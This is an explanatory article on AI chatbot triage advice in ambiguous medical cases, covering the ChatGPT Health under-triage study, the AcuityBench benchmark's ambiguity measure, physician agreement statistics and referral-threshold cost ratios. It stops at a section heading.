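# AI triage advice in ambiguous medical cases: how models should express uncertainty and recommend a level of care

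## Levels of care and the two ways triage advice can fail

Triage means choosing a level of care, that is, where and how soon a person should get medical attention. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department or call a telephone advice line, usually before anyone has made a diagnosis. People also do it for themselves when they have a new pain and decide whether to wait, book an appointment or go to hospital. More and more of them now ask an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT what to do.

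Two polls found that about one in six US adults use AI to help decide whether to seek medical care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In that survey, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, with 25% using them to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI within the past year to help decide whether to seek care. By June, KFF found that 29% used chatbots for health information at least once a month. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), though that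 count includes questions about lab results and exercise plans as well as emergencies.

Many of these people have no easy alternative. KFF found that 18% of those who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment, and 19% said a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the others presumably never had a clinician check the chatbot's answer.

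Before chatbots, people could use symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that take a list of symptoms and return possible causes and advice on urgency. Semigran, Linder and colleagues published an audit of these programs in the *BMJ* in 2015, and researchers still use its 45 patient cases to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### The four-level scale

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of a chatbot's triage advice, which used a four-level scale. The examples below come from the paper's cases.

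| Level | Advice | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Monitor at home | A sore throat with a mild fever |
| B | See a doctor within weeks | A growing mole |
| C | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | Low back pain with general signs of illness, such as fever or weight loss |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Headache, fever and a stiff neck |

Levels C and D differ in the resources a patient needs as well as in how soon the patient needs care. For *AcuityBench*, a larger test built on the same scale, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) told their physicians to choose C if an ordinary outpatient clinic could deal with the problem, and D if the patient needed what an emergency department has on hand, such as rapid laboratory tests, imaging, monitoring or immediate treatment.

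Choosing a level of care is a different task from diagnosing the illness. A growing mole may be a melanoma or may be harmless, and nobody can tell which from a written description, but seeing a doctor within weeks is good advice either way. Likewise, someone with a headache, fever and a stiff neck should go to the hospital without waiting for anyone to confirm meningitis.

The reverse, a correct diagnosis with the wrong level of care, also happens and is more dangerous. In one case that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had thirst, mild nausea and blood results that met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that requires emergency treatment. In several answers, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, named the condition correctly but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, citing the patient's alertness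 and ability to keep fluids down.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Triage advice can be less urgent than the case requires, which is called under-triage, or more urgent, which is called over-triage. Only over-triage is possible in a level A case, the least urgent, and only under-triage is possible in a level D case, the most urgent.

Under-triage delays treatment. A person with meningitis who books an appointment for tomorrow loses hours of treatment, and in some illnesses the harm from such a delay cannot be undone. The harm from over-triage is more spread out. As Linzmayer and colleagues note, it can send people to emergency departments unnecessarily, which adds to crowding and draws staff and equipment away from patients who need them. The person who makes the trip also faces expense, hours in a waiting room and worry. That expense can fall on people who asked a chatbot because they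 could not afford a doctor. In KFF's poll, a third of AI health users with household incomes under $40,000 gave cost as a major reason for asking.

A missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip, but it is harder to decide how many wasted trips are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. A single accuracy score doesn't show this tradeoff. In *AcuityBench*, on 527 cases with one agreed level of care, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level 79% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 78%. But Gemini's advice was too urgent in 18% of cases and not urgent enough in 2.5%, while GPT-5-mini's was too urgent in 5.5% and not urgent enough in 16.5%. Someone who mostly fears missed emergencies would choose Gemini, though someone running an overfull emergency department might prefer GPT-5-mini.

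### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, ran their main test from January 9 to 11, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February.

They wrote two vignettes, or short patient cases, for each of 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. The team then varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a relative or friend had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. These details combine into 16 conditions per vignette, which gives 960 answers in total.

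The researchers asked each question in a new conversation. The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence figure and exactly one letter from A to D, and told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions first. This is called a forced-choice format. One of the journal's reviewers objected in the published review file that real patients do not write this way and that the model might hedge more in free prose. The paper's limitations section now includes this point. The way the study scored answers is still disputed.

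To score a letter, the team needed a right answer for each case. One author collected the relevant clinical guidelines from 56 professional societies. Three physicians then assigned levels independently and settled their differences by discussion. They gave a case a single level when the evidence supported only one (the study's "clear" cases) and two adjacent levels when both seemed reasonable (its "edge" cases). Their agreement before discussion was 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

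That level of agreement is very high, and the procedure probably explains part of it. All three physicians co-wrote the study, they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, and they could choose two levels when one was not enough. Three physicians who didn't know each other and had only the patient's message might well agree less.

The headline results concern the 480 answers to clear cases:

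| Correct level | Answers | Right | Under-triage | Over-triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. The most widely reported figure, shown in the last row, was that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

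The result rests on 64 answers to just two scenarios, the diabetic patient described above and a 36-year-old with asthma. The asthma case produced 28 of the 33 failures. This patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the fuller version of the case, peak flow (a measure of how fast a person can breathe out) had dropped to about 60% of the patient's best, and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, a sign that the lungs are starting to fail. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health mentioned the warning signs but relied on the patient still being able to speak in full sentences. All five failures in the diabetic case came from the version with laboratory values. When ChatGPT Health was given only that patient's symptoms, it recommended the emergency department all 16 times.

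During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right, although the team ran these tests on January 27, possibly on an updated model. Pooling all six scenarios lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the product would miss a real emergency, because the scenarios weren't a random sample of the emergencies people bring to chatbots. The test does show that the product recognized obvious emergencies but often missed one that was still developing.

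The same reviewer made a related point about the 960 answers. Since changing the patient's race or gender barely moved the output, 16 runs of a vignette amount to something much closer to one test repeated than to 16 separate ones. (The study found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but its margins of error were too wide to rule one out.)

The over-triage figure also needs careful interpretation. It covers four scenarios and counts any recommendation above level A, so "see your doctor in the next few weeks" counts the same as "go to the ER now". One of the four scenarios was bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. The physicians labeled it A, and ChatGPT Health recommended something more urgent 31 times out of 32. Many people would find it reasonable for a chatbot to suggest an appointment in that case. The difference between the two versions of each case is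 more informative. When the prompt included test results and examination findings, the product over-triaged in 34% of its answers to level A cases. Without them, the rate was 95%, and most people at home have no such findings to type in.

According to Pulse, a British medical news site, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company updates the model continuously.

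The version in the study is no longer available. It was a separate space inside ChatGPT, offered through a waitlist, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The study's log lists its model as a version of GPT-5-mini. (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the product had 40 million daily users, but that figure appears to cover health questions on ChatGPT as a whole, which is how Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) presents it.) On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a successor, Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the United States. It works within ordinary conversations and can use medical records the user has connected. At launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

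OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians reviewed 3,500 answers to health questions and found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who had written answers with unlimited time and internet access. The reviewers rated whole answers rather than levels of care, so the results don't include an under-triage rate to compare with the 52%.

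*AcuityBench* uses the A to D scale, and its results vary widely between models. On emergencies, error rates in the forced-choice format ranged from below 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. GPT-5-mini, which is closely related to the model in January's ChatGPT Health, got only 13% of level A cases wrong, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health in the Mount Sinai test. The product and the bare model differ, as did the prompts, but a gap this large suggests that error rates depend heavily on which cases researchers choose.

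### The cases with two right answers

The results so far, including the headline rates, cover only cases with one correct level. The other half of the study, 30 vignettes and 480 answers, consisted of edge cases, for which the physicians had allowed two levels. An answer counted as acceptable if it matched either one. By that standard, 96% of ChatGPT Health's answers were acceptable, and only three of the 480 were less urgent than both levels.

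The standard is lenient, though. In 24 of the 30 edge vignettes, the two accepted levels were C and D. These vignettes included possible appendicitis, numbness in one arm that comes and goes (which can warn of a stroke) and a swollen calf after a long flight. Choosing at random between C and D would have scored 100% on all of them. The scoring reasonably avoids penalizing the model for a choice on which physicians might differ, but it cannot show whether the model chose well or arbitrarily between the clinic and the emergency department.

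Some evidence suggests that the choice was not very stable. When the prompt mentioned a relative or friend who had played the symptoms down, the recommendation in edge cases departed from its baseline in 13.3% of answers, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) in a statistical model that compares answers within the same case. A bare majority of the shifts, 21 out of 40, went toward less urgent care. The remark could change the advice mainly when the medical facts were ambiguous, as it had no significant effect on under-triage in clear cases.

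A person with a swollen calf may have a blood clot and has to choose between going to the emergency department tonight and going to a clinic tomorrow or the day after. According to the study's labels, a careful physician could recommend either, but the person can follow only one. What advice should a model give when the right level of care is uncertain?

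## What makes a case ambiguous

A case is ambiguous when competent physicians with the same information choose different levels of care and can each defend the choice. How a model should respond depends partly on why the right level is uncertain. Such disagreement has at least four sources, and asking the patient more questions will resolve only some disagreements. A case's deciding question is the missing fact or judgment that would decide between the competing levels.

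### Four sources of disagreement

Some cases are ambiguous because the description leaves out a fact that affects the level of care. *AcuityBench* includes a case in which a person worried that a piece of candy was stuck in their throat. If the person can drink water and swallow saliva, the candy has probably gone down and left some irritation, and staying home is reasonable. If not, it may be blocking the esophagus, and the person needs an emergency department. The physicians who rated this case for Linzmayer and colleagues chose levels ranging from A to D. Some may have assumed that a person who couldn't swallow would have said so, while others may not have wanted to rely on that. Asking the patient whether they can swallow would remove most of the disagreement.

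In other cases the facts are as complete as they can be outside a hospital, but the risk is middling. Suppose the person with the swollen calf has fully described the flight, the pain and their medical history. Only an ultrasound scan can show whether there is a clot. One physician puts the chance at 10% and another at 20%, and nothing in the description shows who is closer. A difference of that size wouldn't matter if the chance were clearly tiny or clearly high, but it changes the advice near the point where a physician switches from "clinic tomorrow" to "hospital tonight".

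Physicians can also agree on the risk and still choose differently, because they weigh the two errors differently. In another *AcuityBench* case, a woman had passed through a doorway near a bat, and the decision depended on whether it could have touched her. Rabies is very unlikely after such an encounter, but it is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, and treatment before then prevents it. The physician panel's median rating was between C and D, but an independent emergency physician who later reviewed the case chose A. A physician who cannot accept even a remote chance of rabies will send her for treatment. Another may not, because the same reasoning would mean treating everyone who has been in a building with a bat.

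The fourth source is access to care. Suppose that on a Friday evening a man has a slight fever and a red, warm patch spreading slowly on his shin. A physician who assumes that a walk-in clinic opens on Saturday morning will choose C. A colleague who assumes that the next free appointment is on Wednesday may choose D, because C calls for care within 48 hours and the man could not get it in that time. The two may agree completely about the medicine, but they need to know where the man lives, whether he has insurance and which clinics are open.

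Two studies of emergency departments suggest that differences between physicians persist even when they have examined the patient and can order tests. *Physician Variability in Management of Emergency Department Patients with Chest Pain* (2017) covered 4,585 patients and 38 physicians at one hospital. After adjustment for differences between patients, the physicians varied substantially in how often they sent people home. They may have estimated the risk differently or had different attitudes to it, and the study couldn't separate these explanations. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) linked insurance claims to a survey of 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*. Clinicians who scored as more tolerant of risk on one scale admitted slightly fewer patients than projected, but the other scales showed no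 significant association. Attitude to risk therefore probably plays some part, but these results don't support treating it as the main reason physicians differ.

Real cases often combine several sources of ambiguity. One person in *AcuityBench* had hit their head and noticed that their pupils were different sizes. This can be a sign of bleeding inside the skull, but some healthy people have slightly unequal pupils all their lives. The deciding question is whether the difference is new, and an old photograph might answer it. Without one, the physician has to choose a level of care without being able to determine the risk remotely. The panel's middle rating was A, and the independent reviewer chose D. Linzmayer and colleagues attribute mismatches like this one to "threshold judgment", meaning that people recognize the same deciding question but resolve it differently.

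### Hard cases and careless ratings

In an ambiguous case, two physicians can know everything relevant, listen to each other's reasons and still disagree. A hard case has a right answer that many people miss, but knowledge and care are enough to find it. The diabetic patient in the ChatGPT Health test was a hard case, because the blood results met the criteria for an emergency.

Ratings can also differ because physicians rate carelessly or inconsistently, even when the case itself is not ambiguous. A physician who works through a long list of cases will sometimes misread one, click the wrong label or apply a stricter standard at some times than at others. The resulting disagreement looks the same as disagreement caused by ambiguity. The 20 physicians who rated cases for *AcuityBench* handled about 170 each on average, so some errors are likely.

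In principle, two checks can distinguish ambiguous cases from hard ones and from inconsistent ratings. If physicians change their answers after reading the relevant guideline, the case was hard. If the same physician gives a different answer a month later, at least part of the disagreement is inconsistency. The remaining disagreement reflects ambiguity, and a new panel should split over the case in much the same way as the first. These checks are expensive, and a benchmark normally has only one round of ratings.

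### How AcuityBench identifies ambiguity

Linzmayer and colleagues began with 998 cases from five public collections. They kept the existing labels for 247, including the 78 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test and 139 conversations in which physicians had already agreed there was an emergency. They dropped 76 of the remaining 751 before rating, 8 because they weren't in English and the rest because they contained too little information to judge, such as a message in which someone wrote only that an infant had been crying for two hours.

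The remaining 675 cases went to 20 board-certified emergency physicians, who also co-authored the study. Five of them rated each case without seeing the others' answers. They were told to respond as if a stranger had asked them for advice, using only the information provided. They could choose A, B, C or D, or one of three boundary labels (A|B, B|C and C|D) if two neighboring levels were both reasonable. They could also vote to remove a case if they couldn't assign even a boundary label. Eight cases received three or more such votes and were removed, which left 667.

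To measure disagreement, the researchers numbered the levels from A = 1 to D = 4 and compared the ratings of each case in pairs. The distance between two ratings *a* and *b* is

$$d(a,b)=\min_{x\in L(a),\; y\in L(b)}(x-y)^2$$

where *L(a)* is the set of levels that a rating covers. For the rating C this set is {3}, and for C|D it is {3, 4}. The formula takes the closest pair of levels from the two ratings and squares the gap. C and C|D therefore have a distance of 0, because both physicians accept C. Ratings one level apart have a distance of 1, two levels 4 and three levels 9. The score for the whole case is the average over all pairs:

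$$\bar d=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}d(r_i,r_j)$$

Here *n* is the number of valid ratings, and five ratings give ten pairs. Linzmayer and colleagues classified a case as ambiguous if the average was above 0.75 and as consensus otherwise.

For example, a case might have the ratings A, B, C, C|D and D. The pair A and D is three levels apart and contributes 9. Three pairs are two levels apart (A with C, A with C|D, and B with D) and contribute 4 each. Four pairs are one level apart (A with B, B with C, B with C|D, and C with D) and contribute 1 each. The last two pairs (C with C|D, and C|D with D) contribute nothing because their ratings overlap. The sum is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25, and dividing by the ten pairs gives 2.5, far above the cut-off.

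If five physicians choose C, C, C, D and D, six of the ten possible pairs differ by one level and the other four agree, so the average distance is 0.6. This is therefore a consensus case, even though two physicians would send the patient to the emergency department tonight and three would not.

A split between neighboring levels gives at most 0.6, because five physicians can divide no more evenly than three against two, and boundary labels only bring their ratings closer together. When one physician has voted to remove the case and four ratings remain, a two-two split gives 0.67, which is also too low. A case can therefore qualify as ambiguous only if at least two physicians are two or more levels apart. A gap of that size is nearly always enough. With five ratings, the only exceptions occur when the gap is exactly two levels and the other three physicians all use boundary labels.

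| Ratings | Average distance | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, C\|D, D | 2.5 | Ambiguous |
| A, C, C, C, C | 1.6 | Ambiguous |
| B, C, C, C, D | 1.0 | Ambiguous |
| C, C, C, D, D | 0.6 | Consensus |
| C\|D from all five | 0 | Consensus |

The second row of the table shows a weakness of the rule. Four physicians choose C and one chooses A, so the rule classifies the case as ambiguous. The one physician may have noticed something the others missed, or may have misread the message. Squaring the gaps gives a single distant rating a lot of influence. As a result, one physician's mistake can move a case into the ambiguous group, while an even, sincere split between the clinic and the emergency department stays out of it.

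The last two rows affect comparisons between *AcuityBench* and the ChatGPT Health study. The "edge" cases in that study count as consensus in *AcuityBench* because the physicians agreed that both levels were acceptable. The swollen calf is one of these cases, although it is ambiguous in the ordinary sense.

The rule also affects accuracy scores. When five ratings are valid, the benchmark uses the middle one as the label, so C, C, C, D, D becomes a clear C. If a model recommends the emergency department (D) in such a case, the benchmark scores the answer as over-triage, although two of the five physicians chose the same level. Some of the errors on clear cases may be disagreements of this kind.

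### The agreement figures

Of the 667 cases the panel rated, 217 (about a third) were ambiguous. In 70 of those, or about one in ten of all rated cases, at least one physician chose "monitor at home" and at least one other chose "go to the emergency department now".

A broader definition would raise the total. In another 136 rated cases, the physicians agreed enough for the case to count as consensus, but their combined label was a boundary label. Adding these to the 217 gives 353 cases, or 53%, in which the panel's ratings did not settle on a single level. This count still excludes the three-two splits.

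Neither percentage measures how often real health questions are ambiguous. The researchers excluded the agreed emergencies, which would have raised agreement, and the vaguest messages, which would probably have lowered it. More than half of the rated cases were posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask physicians for advice. People may be more likely to post there when they can't tell how serious a problem is. The physicians split over 37% of these posts, compared with 27% of the rated conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test health conversations.

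Linzmayer and colleagues summarize agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within cases to the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average distance between ratings of the same case. *D*ₑ is the average distance expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random among the cases. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that two physicians who rated the same case agree no better than two who rated different cases.

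Alpha was 0.545 across all 667 cases, meaning the physicians' ratings differed a little less than half as much as they would have if shuffled. It was 0.863 for the 450 consensus cases and 0.041 for the 217 ambiguous cases.

The last figure is low partly because of how the researchers formed the group, so it isn't good evidence that physicians are guessing in a third of cases. The researchers put cases in that group because their ratings were far apart, then measured agreement on the same ratings. If five people rated every case by rolling a four-sided die, some cases would get similar numbers by luck and others would get widely scattered ones. Sorting the cases by scatter would then produce one group with high agreement and one with none, even though the ratings were random. The contrast between 0.863 and 0.041 therefore can't show that there are two kinds of cases. The overall figure of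 0.545, which doesn't depend on this sorting, shows that the ratings carry a good deal of information about the cases, but also that a single physician's rating is an unreliable standard for judging a model.

Some evidence suggests that the panel's widest disagreements were more than rating mistakes. The independent emergency physician reviewed 20 cases with ratings from A to D and named a source of uncertainty in each, such as whether the patient had an allergic reaction or ordinary swelling after an injury. However, only one physician reviewed these selected cases, and a physician who has just seen five conflicting ratings will naturally look for a reason. A second round of ratings by the same panel would be stronger evidence.

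The panelists also had unusually similar backgrounds. All 20 physicians belonged to the emergency medicine department at Columbia University in New York, and 17 worked in urban emergency departments. Colleagues in one department probably have similar ideas about which clinics and tests a patient can get, so the panel's answers may understate disagreement over access to care. Family doctors, who see many swollen calves that turn out to be harmless, might also set different thresholds. Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge that other specialties could shift the thresholds, especially for less urgent cases.

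Even so, the *AcuityBench* panel agreed much less than the three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study, who reached 0.90 on a similar measure. The panel worked mostly from patients' messages and had no chance to settle on a common standard.

### How well people agree on triage elsewhere

Disagreement over triage also occurs outside chat messages. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, on which a nurse rates each arriving patient from level I (most critical) to level V (least critical). In *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018) gave standard written scenarios to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, all trained in the index. Agreement among the nurses, measured by alpha, was 0.730 (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.767).

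That is better than the *AcuityBench* panel's result, but the nurses matched the official answer key only 59.2% of the time, so raters can agree fairly well with one another and still be wrong by the official standard. The nurses were most accurate on scenarios of medium urgency (76.4%) and least accurate on the most urgent ones (44.1%). More experienced nurses did no better overall. Because the scenarios had official answers, many of the errors presumably came from hard cases rather than ambiguous ones, unless the key itself is debatable.

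Physicians seem to agree more when the choice is simpler. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians from a group of ten answer three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. When the cases had their original wording, before the researchers altered details such as tone, pairs of physicians gave the same answer 92.7% of the time (alpha = 0.843).

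The pooled alpha overstates how well physicians agree on any one decision, though. Alpha for the separate questions was lower, at 0.67 for managing at home, 0.79 for a visit and 0.73 for a resource. Most cases have the same answer to a given question, usually no to home care alone and yes to a visit, so two physicians would often agree by chance, and alpha corrects for this. Pooling mixes questions that usually get a "yes" with one that usually gets a "no", which makes chance agreement look rarer and so raises alpha.

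Gourabathina and colleagues attribute the lower figure for home care to disagreement over where self-care ends and treatment begins. The wording may also have contributed, since physicians could answer yes to both home care and a visit, for example when a patient should take a painkiller and make an appointment. The question about visits counts a clinic, an urgent care center and an emergency department as the same answer, so a physician who would choose C and one who would choose D both say yes.

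| Study | Raters | Choice | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | 20 emergency physicians | Four levels and three boundary labels | 0.545 |
| Mistry and colleagues | 87 nurses | Five levels | 0.730 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 10 physicians | Yes or no, three questions | 0.67 to 0.79 |

These figures come from different cases and scales, so they can't be used to rank the raters. The source of the text also seems to matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, alpha was 0.913 for exam-style vignettes and 0.711 for posts from r/AskDocs. That forum produced the highest share of ambiguous cases among the larger collections in *AcuityBench*. Vignette authors know which facts matter and choose what to include accordingly, but patients and people who consult a chatbot often don't know.

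Researchers can also judge triage from hospital records, by comparing a nurse's decision with what happened next. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients at 21 emergency departments in Northern California who had a severe heart attack, a tear in the aorta or bleeding around the brain. By the researchers' definition, which relies on the treatment and resources each patient later needed, nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), applied this approach to 5.3 million adult visits and classified 32.2% as mistriaged, with 28.9% over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged.

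The finding that a third of patients were mistriaged doesn't mean that a third of cases were ambiguous, even though the share of ambiguous cases in *AcuityBench* is about the same. The hospital studies used hindsight to judge triage decisions, and nobody gave a second opinion based on what the nurse knew at the time. Fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta came in complaining of chest pain. A nurse who gave one of the others a middle priority may have made the same choice most colleagues would have made, but it still counts as under-triage. The records also include only the decision of the nurse on duty, so they don't show whether another nurse would have disagreed.

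The over-triage labels need particular caution. When two of the researchers checked 50 records from the high-risk group by hand, they agreed with more than 95% of the labels for under-triage and correct triage but with fewer than half of those for over-triage. Many of the patients whose labels they disputed had correctly received top priority. Some, for example, had a heart attack that the ambulance crew had already diagnosed, and they passed through the emergency department too quickly to receive the treatments the algorithm looked for. This problem is specific to very sick patients, so the check doesn't show how many over-triage labels in the larger study are wrong.

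Under-triage usually has limited consequences inside a hospital. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, found that very sick patients whom nurses had under-triaged waited about 8 minutes longer for care than those triaged correctly. These patients were already in the hospital, where staff could notice if they got worse. Someone at home who follows a chatbot's advice to see a doctor tomorrow may wait a day without anyone monitoring them.

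## How a probability becomes a recommendation

Suppose two physicians read the message from the person with the swollen calf, and both estimate a 12% chance of an emergency. One recommends the emergency department tonight and the other a clinic tomorrow. Both can be right, because the level of care also depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

### The referral threshold

In its simplest form, the decision has two options: send the person to the emergency department or don't. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, *M* the cost of missing one and *U* the cost of an unnecessary referral. "Cost" covers everything bad about the error, including lost health, money, time and worry. A physician who sends the person can err only by causing an unnecessary trip, which has probability 1 − *p*. A physician who doesn't can err only by missing an emergency, which has probability *p*. Sending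 is better when its expected cost is lower:

$$(1-p)\,U < p\,M$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p > \frac{U}{U+M}=\frac{1}{1+R},\qquad R=\frac{M}{U}$$

The fraction is the referral threshold, the probability above which referring the person is the better choice. *R* is the cost ratio, the number of unnecessary referrals considered as bad as one missed emergency.

If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the threshold for sending someone is a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Among eleven people at that risk, on average one has an emergency and ten don't. Sending all of them causes ten unnecessary trips and sending none misses one emergency, and at this ratio the two outcomes are equally bad. If missing an emergency is 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%. The person with the swollen calf has a 12% risk, so a physician who uses a ratio of 10 should send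 them and a physician who uses a ratio of 5 should not.

| Cost ratio | Referral threshold | Advice at a 12% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Not the emergency department |
| 5 | 17% | Not the emergency department |
| 10 | 9% | Emergency department |
| 100 | 1% | Emergency department |

The same arithmetic applies to the woman who passed the bat in the doorway. Rabies is so deadly, and a course of injections so minor by comparison, that a physician might reasonably use a ratio in the thousands. If two physicians agree that her risk is 1 in 5,000, one who uses a ratio of 10,000 will send her for treatment, while one who uses 1,000 will leave her at home.

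When the risk is close to the threshold, the wrong choice adds little harm on average. For someone who considers a missed case 10 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, sending a person with a 10% risk has an expected harm equal to 0.9 unnecessary trips, and not sending them has an expected harm equal to 1.0. The wrong choice adds much more harm when the risk is far from the threshold.

This way of thinking entered medicine as a rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*) and credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. *B* is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and *H* is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. In triage, then, a missed emergency should be weighed only by the harm that going tonight would have prevented. A melanoma can kill,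 but a few weeks' wait for an appointment usually changes little, so a growing mole doesn't justify a trip to the emergency department.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a third option, testing first, and gives two probability thresholds. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Triage also has middle options, such as a clinic visit tomorrow or a further question to the patient.

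An example with invented costs shows how a middle option changes the advice. Count an unnecessary emergency visit as 1 and an unnecessary clinic visit as 0.2. For a person who does have an emergency, count staying home as 20 and waiting for tomorrow's clinic as 10. The expected costs are then

- 20*p* for staying home
- 10*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) for the clinic
- 1 − *p* for the emergency department

Staying home is best below a risk of about 2%, the clinic from 2% to about 7%, and the emergency department above that. If the person can't get to a clinic, staying home is best below about 5% and the emergency department is best above it. Someone with a 6% risk should therefore go to a clinic if they can get to one and to the emergency department if they can't.

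### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's answers

Any model that recommends levels of care trades the risk of recommending too little care against the risk of recommending too much, whether or not its developer chose the tradeoff. When ChatGPT Health told a patient with an emergency to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, it may have underestimated the risk, or it may have estimated the risk well but applied too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. Better medical knowledge would fix only the first problem.

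To separate the two, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reused the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Each model ran at three reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers, giving 18 configurations.

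For each case, the researchers first asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning consequences or decisions. In a separate conversation, they gave the same case and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They could then estimate the stated probability at which a model's answers switched from no to yes. A model that switches at probability *t* behaves as if a missed emergency were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as an unnecessary trip. If it switches at 20%, for example, it behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad.

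The probabilities ranked the cases well, as measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the primary set, which left out cases where the physicians had accepted both levels C and D, AUROC ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers added those edge cases and counted them as emergencies, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 for the four featured models at high reasoning, and as low as 0.86 among all 18 configurations.

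The systems ranked cases about equally well but gave quite different advice. On the primary set, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. With no stated priorities, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients there. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals rather than an inability to recognize who was sick.

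The default cost ratios recovered from the models favored safety moderately to strongly, and they varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that switched to a cheaper setting could therefore change how readily its chatbot sends people to the emergency department without anyone deciding to. A single ratio for each configuration, combined with the model's own probabilities, generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the yes-or-no answers.

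A high recovered ratio doesn't guarantee safe advice, however, because it is relative to the model's own probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often cases were emergencies. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% to cases that turn out to be emergencies half the time, and starts referring patients at that probability. Its recovered ratio is 9, which looks cautious. But the patients it keeps at home include many with a real risk just under 50%, and a physician who knew the real risk would need a ratio of about 1 to give the same advice.

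### Stating the ratio in the prompt

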